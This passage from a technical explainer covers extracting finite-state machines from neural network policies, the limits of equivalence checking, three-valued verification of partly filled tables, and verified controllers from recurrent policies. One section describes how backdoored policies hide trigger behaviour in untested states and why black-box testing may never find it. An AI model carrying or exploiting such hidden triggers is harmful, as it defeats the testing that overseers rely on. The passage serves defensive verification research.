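5. It asks for the remaining entries and proposes a machine with three states, which is correct.

| Observations so far | Action now | Action after one more red light |
|---|---|---|
| none | go | stop |
| red | stop | stop |
| depot sign | go | go |

L* filled all 12 cells of the final machine using 23 sequences, including the empty one, each at most three observations long. The rollouts never contained some of these sequences, such as a red light before any sign and several routes with two signs. The counterexample in step 3 does appear in the rollouts, so an analyst can check each proposed machine against the existing recordings before running new tests.

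Queries also remove the computational obstacle to finding a smallest machine. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) point out in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that L* can find one in polynomial time if the teacher answers both types of query. Muškardin puts the worst case on the order of kn² + n log m queries when counterexamples are processed efficiently, where k is the number of input symbols, n is the number of states and m is the length of the longest counterexample. This count excludes the tests needed to answer the equivalence queries.

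### The question nobody can answer exactly

An analyst can answer membership queries by running the neural network. No practical method decides in general whether a network and a machine agree on every possible sequence, so researchers answer equivalence queries approximately.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a second automaton to find sequences to test on the network. The method divides the network's memory vectors into regions, treats each region as a state, and compares the resulting automaton with the one L* proposes. When the two disagree on a sequence, the method runs the network on it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the method returns the sequence to L* as a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the method splits one of the regions and compares again.

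Every counterexample found this way is a real difference between the network and the proposed machine, so the method adds a state only when it has evidence from the network. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that two automata can match each other while both differ from the network. In one of their experiments, the check accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

The check can still find mistakes that ordinary testing misses. One network, trained on 40,000 examples to recognize simple email addresses, classified all of them and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond one that the researchers had supplied at the start. However, the method did not produce a usable model of this network either. The best model it proposed had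 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples.

On networks that had learned to recognize balanced parentheses, random sampling ended with machines that handled only two or three levels of nesting, while the method of Weiss and colleagues reached eight levels. The method also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, even though that network had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

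Muškardin found that this check can give false confidence too. The comparison used networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars until they made no mistakes on the training or validation strings. Each version ran L* with a limit of 500 seconds but answered the equivalence queries differently. One used the check of Weiss and colleagues, one drew random strings, and one used guided tests. A guided test goes to a known state of the proposed machine, takes a random walk, and ends with a sequence that can tell states apart. The table gives the number of states in each final machine.

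| Tomita grammar | Check of Weiss and colleagues | Random strings | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

For grammar 3, two of the checks accepted a five-state machine. This machine matches the grammar exactly, so an analyst would have good reason to think the network had learned the rule perfectly. Guided tests then found strings on which the network breaks the rule, and the next two proposed machines had 60 and 350 states.

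The size of the 3,945-state machine mainly shows that the network does not implement the simple rule everywhere. The larger machine is not a better explanation for a reader, and it may not be the final answer. The five-state machine may still be a useful summary of how the network handles most strings, if the analyst does not present it as complete. Agreement between all three checks, as on grammar 4, is evidence that an extracted machine is right, but not proof.

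Extraction can also work without equivalence queries. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, have the network label every prefix of some sampled strings, arrange the prefixes in a tree, and merge those with the same label and very similar memory vectors. They recovered machines that matched their networks on all seven Tomita grammars. But the procedure doesn't search for counterexamples, so any difference that the sampled strings miss remains in the extracted machine.

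### Transformers and states absent from training

Adriaensen and Maene adapted the method of Weiss and colleagues to small transformers and to Moore machines. They used the transformer's activations just before the output instead of a recurrent network's memory vector.

One of their tasks was to recognize strings that consist only of 1s. The correct machine needs a "garbage" state, which it enters after the first 0 and never leaves. When the researchers trained transformers only on acceptable strings, no training example reached that state. On test sequences of 100 symbols, the transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong. The extracted machines had no garbage state and predicted the transformers' answers at those positions perfectly.

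Here, querying the network gave a correct description of its behavior in situations missing from its training. An analyst who filled the blank from the intended rule would have wrongly predicted that the network rejects any string containing a 0.

Results for the parity task were less reliable. Transformers had to report whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, and they learned this only for strings shorter than the 32 symbols used in training. In two of three runs, the extraction still returned a perfect parity machine. Across the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time on the last ten of 100 positions. The equivalence check had used short strings, where the transformers followed the rule.

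### Teachers that cannot answer

Some membership queries have no answer, because the test is impossible, requires too many resources or is forbidden. *Learning Minimal Deterministic Automata from Inexperienced Teachers*, by Leucker and Neider (2012), deals with teachers that can reply "don't know".

Stan and colleagues describe an earlier solution that treats "don't know" as a third answer beside "accept" and "reject". L* then learns a machine with some outputs unspecified, and a minimization step produces the smallest automaton that fits the specified outputs. Wiener, Solko-Breslin and colleagues adapt L* to a teacher whose information is limited to a finite number of tests or incomplete in other ways, and use a constraint solver to help fill in the missing information. Laumen and colleagues replace the equivalence query with a validity query because they accept any automaton that separates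 the two given sets of words.

These methods can produce a complete machine from incomplete answers, but the entries a solver fills in are still guesses about the policy. Someone describing an agent should therefore list the unanswered queries and mark the entries that depend on them.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for designing controllers that makes better use of the difference between don't-care and don't-know. The method starts with a mathematical model of the environment. For each query, the program checks whether the history can occur. If it cannot, the entry is a don't-care. Otherwise, the program calls a planner, which simulates possible futures and recommends an action. The planner works out an action only when L* needs one, whereas Bork and colleagues took their answers from a strategy computed in advance.

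When L* proposes a controller, another program checks whether it is safe enough. In the paper's example, a robot moves around a grid four cells wide and sees only the color of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot must avoid bad cells and stay on the grid with probability above 0.7. The first proposal always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and the probability of this is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the program rejects the proposal and returns this path. L* then finds a controller with four states that moves right three times before turning. Its chance of staying safe is at least 0.9³, or about 0.73.

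In a task that requires 50 moves to the right and then one down, the method produced a verified 53-state controller in 139 seconds. A program that tries controllers of increasing size did not find one in ten minutes. But the method failed on each of five random 20-by-20 grids with a required safety of 50 percent, while the other program found one-state controllers for four of them. L* also slows down when there are many possible observations.

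The final check shows that the controller is safe, but not that it acts as the planner would. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the two may differ, because learning stops as soon as a proposal is good enough. This is fine for a designer, but an analyst who stopped at the same point could end up with a safe machine as an inaccurate model of an unsafe policy.

### What certainty would cost

An equivalence query has an exact answer if the analyst knows the maximum number of states the policy can have. T. S. Chow's W-method, published in 1978, gives a finite set of tests for this case. Suppose the model has n states and the policy has at most k more:

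1. Take the model to each of its n states by a known sequence.
2. From each state, try every sequence of k + 1 observations.
3. After each of these, add sequences that can tell the model's states apart.

If the policy passes all the tests, it is equivalent to the model. The tests in step 2 are long enough because a shortest path to an undiscovered difference never has to pass through the same extra state twice.

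The number of tests grows quickly with the number of extra states and observations. With four observations, one extra state requires 4² = 16 sequences from each state, and five require 4⁶ = 4,096. The three-state driver that L* found needs only one sequence in step 3, a single red light, so allowing for five extra states takes 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 tests, some of them redundant. For a Pong table with 374 observations, even one extra state would require 374² = 139,876 sequences from each state.

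Any particular value of k is also hard to justify. Muškardin warns that a system built to a ten-state specification may have more states because of bugs. A recurrent network has a continuous memory, so an analyst has even less reason to assume it has few states. The W-method's result is therefore conditional, and the analyst should report it as, for example, "correct if the policy has at most eight states".

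Random tests can provide a weaker guarantee at a much lower price. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the accepted machine is wrong on no more than a share ε of sequences, the number of tests in the t-th equivalence check is

tests = (ln(1/δ) + t ln 2) / ε

With ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the first check needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. Later checks need more because each check gets half the remaining allowance for error. The guarantee covers only sequences drawn in the same way as the tests, so, like coverage estimates, it does not carry over to new conditions.

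### When someone chose the behavior in the blanks

Random testing is least useful when someone has deliberately hidden unusual behavior. Suppose a vehicle behaves like the three-state driver except after one sequence of 20 observations. A random sequence of that length matches it with probability 1/4²⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Guided tests do little better, because a tester can't use the model's states to find the sequence. The W-method would have to allow for about 20 extra states and test around 4.4 trillion sequences from each state.

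Hardware engineers face this problem with Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's design. A Trojan that affects only unspecified states doesn't contradict the specification, and tests based on the specification have no expected results for those states. Designers can use this freedom to build a cheaper circuit, but an attacker can also use it to hide a Trojan.

A backdoored policy acts normally until an attacker's trigger appears in its observations. Ordinary rollouts contain no trigger, so the extracted model's cells for it are blank or have no column at all. If a minimization program fills them by copying the policy's normal behavior, the model will show the agent as harmless even when the trigger is present.

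One defense makes such situations harder to reach instead of searching for them. In 2022, Shubham Bharti and colleagues proposed collecting observations from an environment known to be free of triggers and finding the main directions in which they vary. The defense then projects every later observation onto those directions before the policy receives it, which removes any part of the input that normal observations do not contain. Bharti and colleagues proved that the cleaned policy performs nearly as well as it should if the defense has enough clean observations and the trigger lies outside those directions.

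A trigger made of ordinary observations in an unusual order would not meet that condition. The projection could also remove harmless but important information, such as the flashing of a red light if the clean observations contained only steady ones. An analyst who extracts a model after adding this defense models the policy and the projection together, so the result may not match the original policy.

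Also in 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier so that a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the changed and original versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. A policy that chooses from a fixed set of actions is a kind of classifier, so the result also applies to membership queries about it. L* could fill every cell of its table for a policy with such a backdoor, and the extracted model could pass every feasible equivalence check, without revealing the backdoor.

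## Verifying properties while blanks stay unknown

Some blanks remain after testing, but an analyst can still prove things about the agent without guessing what is in them. A property is true if it holds in every completion of the table and false if it fails in every completion. If it holds in some completions and fails in others, it is unknown. The traffic-light table gives one example of each:

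| Property | Completions in which it holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If a route has only clear road before a city sign and no later sign, the vehicle stops at every red light after the sign | 16,384 of 16,384 | true |
| The vehicle stops at every red light on every route | 0 of 16,384 | false |
| The vehicle stops at a red light before any sign | 4,096 of 16,384 | unknown |

The first property is true because the city sign takes the vehicle to S1, and clear roads and red lights then move it only between S1 and S3. The second is false because a depot sign followed by a red light leads to S2, where the vehicle drives on. Both results depend only on filled cells, but the third property depends on the blank cell for S0 and red.

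The condition about clear road in the first property is necessary. If a red light comes before the city sign, the run passes through the blank for S0 and red, and may then reach another blank at the sign. Without this condition, the claim "after a city sign, the vehicle stops at red lights" is therefore unknown.

A verdict can also depend on how many states the policy has. Suppose the vehicle meets a red light before any sign and the road then clears. The vehicle drives on in all 16,384 completions, because a clear road leads from each of the four states to a state with the action "go". But the real policy might have a fifth state in which the vehicle stays put when the road clears. Unless the analyst knows that four states are enough, they should allow a blank to lead to a state outside the table, which makes this property unknown. The verdicts on the first two properties don't change, because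 they depend only on filled cells.

### Must and may transitions

Larsen and Thomsen (1988), in *A modal process logic*, introduced a way to describe a partly specified system, for designers who want to leave some decisions open. Larsen's *Modal Specifications* defines such a description as a set of states with two kinds of labeled transition. Every finished system has to contain the must transitions and is allowed to contain the may transitions. Every must transition is also a may transition.

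A more detailed description M refines a looser description L if their start states match under two conditions, which also apply to every later pair of matched states:

- For each may transition of M, L has a may transition with the same label, and the two next states match.
- For each must transition of L, M has a must transition with the same label, and the two next states match.

In a finished system, the two kinds of transition coincide. Refinement therefore removes options or makes them compulsory, but never adds new ones.

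To apply this to an extracted model, the analyst turns each filled cell into a must transition and each blank into a set of may transitions, one to each state that could fill it. The blank for S0 and red gets four may transitions, plus a fifth to a state that stands for any state missing from the table. That state allows any behavior and requires none.

A claim that something always happens is verified only if it holds along all may transitions. Only a counterexample made entirely of must transitions refutes it. "The vehicle stops at every red light" is refuted because must transitions lead from the depot sign to a red light where the vehicle does not stop. "The vehicle stops at a red light before any sign" fails along some may transitions but no must transitions, so it stays unknown.

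Both may and must transitions are needed. Godefroid (2013) points out in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* that traditional simplified models can be used to prove only claims about all possible behavior. Models with both kinds of transition can be used to prove and disprove any property in the usual logics, with the same amount of computation.

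The definition allows a finished system to contain none of the may transitions for a blank, or several at once, whereas a completed table has exactly one next state in each cell. An analysis based on may and must transitions can therefore leave a property unknown even when the property has the same truth value in every completion of the table.

### A quick check and an exact one

Model checking automatically verifies whether a model of a system satisfies a property. In *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, Bruns and Godefroid extended it to systems too large to explore fully. They represent everything unexplored by a single extra state that leads only to itself and in which every fact is unknown. In the traffic-light table, all seven blanks would lead to this state.

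Their check gives a property one of three values, ordered false, unknown, true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged. A true or false result also holds in every more complete version of the model. For CTL, a common logic that can express claims such as "on every route, the vehicle eventually stops", the running time grows in proportion to the length of the property multiplied by the size of the model, as it does for an ordinary check.

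The answer "unknown" is less reliable, because the quick check can return it even when the result is the same whatever the blank contains. Suppose a town's rule requires vehicles to stop at a red light before any sign, and a delivery company's rule forbids it. The vehicle must break one of the rules. But the quick check evaluates each rule separately and gets "unknown" for both, so it also returns "unknown" for whether the vehicle breaks at least one.

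Bruns and Godefroid show in *Generalized Model Checking* why the quick check loses precision. It is equivalent to two ordinary checks of a property in which "stops" and "does not stop" count as separate facts. The property is true if it passes the pessimistic check, which treats all unknown facts as false, and false if it fails the optimistic check, which treats them all as true. In the example, the pessimistic check treats both "stops" and "does not stop" as false for the vehicle, which no completion allows.

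They therefore define an exact check, which returns "unknown" only if one completion satisfies the property and another violates it. The check has to search twice, once for a completion that satisfies the property and once for a completion that satisfies its negation. Completions here can add states and can fill the same blank differently on different visits.

The search is much harder than the quick check. It is NP-complete for properties that combine facts about a single state and EXPTIME-complete for CTL. For CTL, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the property but only quadratically with the number of states, so the search can still be practical for short properties.

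For linear-time properties, which describe single runs, Bruns and Godefroid gave the same exponential time bound. Godefroid and Piterman's *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* corrected this to a double exponential. The time is still polynomial in the size of the model, but the degree of the polynomial depends on the property.

If the number of states is fixed, an analyst could instead try every completion. This is easy for the traffic-light table, which has 16,384 completions. It is infeasible for the SWE-agent machine of Cho and colleagues, which has 25 states and about 549 blanks, giving 25⁵⁴⁹ completions, a number with 768 digits. It makes more sense to run the quick check first and use the exact one only for important properties that come back unknown.

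### Which blanks a run can reach

So far the blanks could matter in any sequence of observations, including sequences that the environment cannot produce. With a model of the environment, an analyst can find out which blanks a run can actually reach:

1. Start with the pair made of the environment's start state and the machine's start state.
2. For each pair, list the observations the environment can produce there and look up the machine's next state.
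3. Work out how the environment can change after the machine's action, and add the resulting pairs to the list.
4. If a lookup hits a blank, mark the blank as reachable and continue with every state that could fill it.
5. Stop when no new pairs appear.

Any blank left unmarked is a true don't-care under that model of the environment. The marked blanks are possible don't-knows, although some may be reachable only if an earlier blank has particular contents.

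Suppose every route has exactly one sign, and red lights can appear anywhere. The environment model then only has to record whether the vehicle has passed its sign. A run can reach the blank for S0 and red straight away. Which of the six sign blanks it can reach afterwards depends on what that cell contains:

| Content of the cell for S0 and red | Sign blanks that a run can then reach |
|---|---|
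| S0 | none |
| S1 | the four in the rows for S1 and S3 |
| S2 | the two in the row for S2 |
| S3 | the four in the rows for S1 and S3 |

For example, if the cell contains S2, the vehicle is in S2 before it has passed its sign, so a city or depot sign can still appear there. All seven blanks are therefore marked, but testing the policy once at a red light before any sign could rule out at least two of them.

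If the environment model also excludes red lights before the first sign, no run reaches a blank. Provided the map is accurate, the analyst can then verify every property of the machine on these routes with an ordinary two-valued check, even though seven of the table's 16 cells are empty.

### Probability ranges

If the environment is random and the model includes its probabilities, the blanks give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose each route has one red light. It comes before the sign on 10 percent of routes, after a city sign on 60 percent and after a depot sign on 30 percent. The vehicle stops after a city sign and drives on after a depot sign, so its action is unknown only on the first 10 percent. It therefore stops on at least 60 percent of routes and at most 70 percent.

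The three verdicts also apply to requirements on the probability. "The vehicle stops on at least 55 percent of routes" is true, "at least 80 percent" is false, and "at least 65 percent" is unknown. Unlike a point guess for the blank, the range requires no assumption about which filling is more likely. More rollouts of the same kind would not narrow the range, so it isn't a confidence interval.

The width of the range depends on whether a blank must have the same content on every visit. Suppose 4 percent of routes have a working red light before the sign, where the vehicle should stop, and another 6 percent have a broken light stuck on red, where it should drive on. The observation is "red" in both cases, so both use the cell for S0 and red. If the content can differ between visits, the vehicle is wrong at these lights on 0 to 10 percent of routes. If the content is fixed, the range is only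 4 to 6 percent, because the vehicle either always drives on and is wrong on 4 percent of routes, or always stops and is wrong on 6 percent.

The wider range is usually easier to calculate. The analyst can treat each blank as a new choice at every visit and find the best and worst choices with value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate for each pair of environment state and machine state. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that value iteration can handle millions of states. For the narrower range, the program has to compare whole combinations of entries, and their number grows exponentially with the number of blanks. The wider range is also safer if the policy can detect differences between lights that the table groups together as "red".

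### Verified controllers from recurrent policies

Researchers have verified controllers extracted from recurrent networks in much larger environments, though they fill the controller's entries before they verify it. Carr, Jansen and Topcu, in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), combine extraction and verification in a loop:

1. Train a recurrent network on runs generated from a model of the environment.
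2. Extract a controller with the bottleneck method of Koul and colleagues.
3. Combine the controller with the environment model. The result is a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left open.
4. Calculate the probability that the chain satisfies the required property, by solving a system of linear equations.
5. If the probability is too low, find the critical pairs of environment state and memory state, and improve the network or the controller there.

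In a small example, the agent starts at random in one of three places that look identical and must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state, which always chooses "up", succeeds only a third of the time. A controller with two memory states, which alternates between "up" and "down", meets the requirement.

To decide what to improve in step 5, the program measures how evenly the controller spreads its probability over the actions at the critical pairs. If the probabilities are close to uniform, the network is probably extrapolating to inputs it has not seen, so the program trains it on more runs from those situations. If the choice is clear, the program adds memory states instead. This measurement can reveal some guessed entries, but a network can also assign high probability to a wrong action on an unfamiliar input.

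The controller's actions come from querying the network for every pair of memory state and observation. Its memory updates come from recorded runs, and neither paper describes a rule for updates missing from those runs.

In the main test, an agent must reach a target on a square grid without hitting fixed obstacles or a moving one. The 2021 paper compares the method with PRISM-POMDP, a program that computes controllers directly from the environment model.

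| Grid | States | Verified success probability | Time | PRISM-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.92 | 160 s | 0.93 |
| 5 × 5 | 2,725 | 0.95 | 312 s | out of memory |
| 10 × 10 | 49,060 | 0.85 | 2,561 s | out of memory |
| 20 × 20 | 798,040 | 0.98 | 8,173 s | out of memory |
| 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | 0.97 | 61,350 s | out of memory |

The 2020 paper reports 0.90 for the 10 × 10 grid, with the same running time. A 40 × 40 grid exceeded the time limit of about 28 hours. On the 5 × 5 grid, verification took 2.2 of the 312 seconds, and training the network took two thirds.

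For the two largest grids, the researchers trained the network on runs from smaller ones. The calculation still covers every situation the controller can reach in the larger grids.

Lexpop, the system of Hudák and colleagues, replaces the training step with deep reinforcement learning and verifies the extracted controller with the program Storm. If the environment is in state s, the controller is in memory state n and the observation is z, the chance of moving to s′ and n′ is

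P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a)

Here δ gives the controller's action probabilities, η gives the probabilities of its next memory state, and T gives the environment's response to each action a. The formula is undefined if δ or η is blank for any pair that a run can reach.

Lexpop can extract the controller by training a second network with a small, fixed number of memory states. It then avoids blanks by querying that network for every pair of memory state and observation, so the entries for pairs missing from the data are the second network's estimates of what the original network would do.

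There can be many such entries. In the benchmark evade-n17, the environment has about 158,000 observations and the controller has three memory states, which makes about 474,000 pairs of observation and memory state. The training data contain just over a million steps, about two per pair on average. Since some situations recur far more often than others, many pairs probably have no data, though some of those may be unreachable.

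The table compares the original network's value, obtained by simulation, with the values of the verified controllers this method produces. SAYNT is a program that searches for controllers using the environment model. Higher values are better in every row.

| Benchmark | States | Measure | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Controller, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | probability | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
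| evade-n17 | 314,000 | probability | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | probability | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | reward | −16.12 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | reward | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |

The controllers have only three memory states each and beat SAYNT on the four larger benchmarks. They also perform nearly as well as the networks, although similar averages don't show that a network and its controller choose the same actions.

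Lexpop can also verify a controller against a whole family of environments. A separate program finds the environment in which the controller does worst, and the network then trains on that environment too. On a family of 400 environments with moving obstacles and up to 262,000 states each, the average worst-case value was −87 for Lexpop and −2,114 for an earlier method, although the earlier method did better on two small families. For the traffic-light agent, a family could include towns with one sign per route and towns with two, so the result would still apply if the agent moved from one kind of town to the other.

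In another family, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. The second network matched the original when the researchers removed the limit on its memory, so the limit caused the gap. The controller's verified value was still correct for the controller, but it became a worse guide to the network's performance.

### From the controller to the network

A result from either system applies to the extracted controller in the modeled environment. Carr and colleagues (2021) write that the guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. Verifying a recurrent network directly is difficult because the usual approach copies the network once for each time step, which fixes the length of the runs, and because existing solvers scale badly with network size.

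The simplest solution is to have the extracted controller drive the vehicle instead of the network. The guarantee then applies to the system in use, and a wrongly guessed entry no longer misdescribes that system, because the table determines what the controller does.

An analyst could also keep the altered network that the bottleneck method produces. Its memory takes only finitely many values (at most 6,561 codes with eight three-valued units), so a program can start from the first pair of environment state and memory code, query the altered network at each new pair, and continue until no new pairs appear. This search fills every reachable entry with the altered network's real response. The resulting guarantee covers the altered network but not the original, which may behave differently, as the Breakout agent did.

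To draw conclusions about the original network, the analyst has to bound how often its actions differ from the controller's. Suppose both are deterministic, and verification gives the controller a 98 percent chance of a safe route. The analyst then runs the network on 3,000 new routes drawn from the environment model and finds that the controller would have chosen the same action at every step. By the rule of three, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that the two differ on fewer than 0.1 percent of routes. Because their runs are identical until they first differ, the network's chance of a safe route is then at least 97.9 percent.

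The same 3,000 runs could estimate the network's safety directly, but one comparison of the network with the controller covers every property of a route, including properties the analyst thinks of later. If the policy chooses actions at random, the analyst has to compare the action probabilities at each step, because two samples from the same distribution can differ.

A guarantee with complete certainty, rather than 95 percent, requires a proof that the network and the controller agree on every history the environment model can produce. That proof would cover only observations in the model, so it would not apply to a flashing red light if the model contains only steady red lights.
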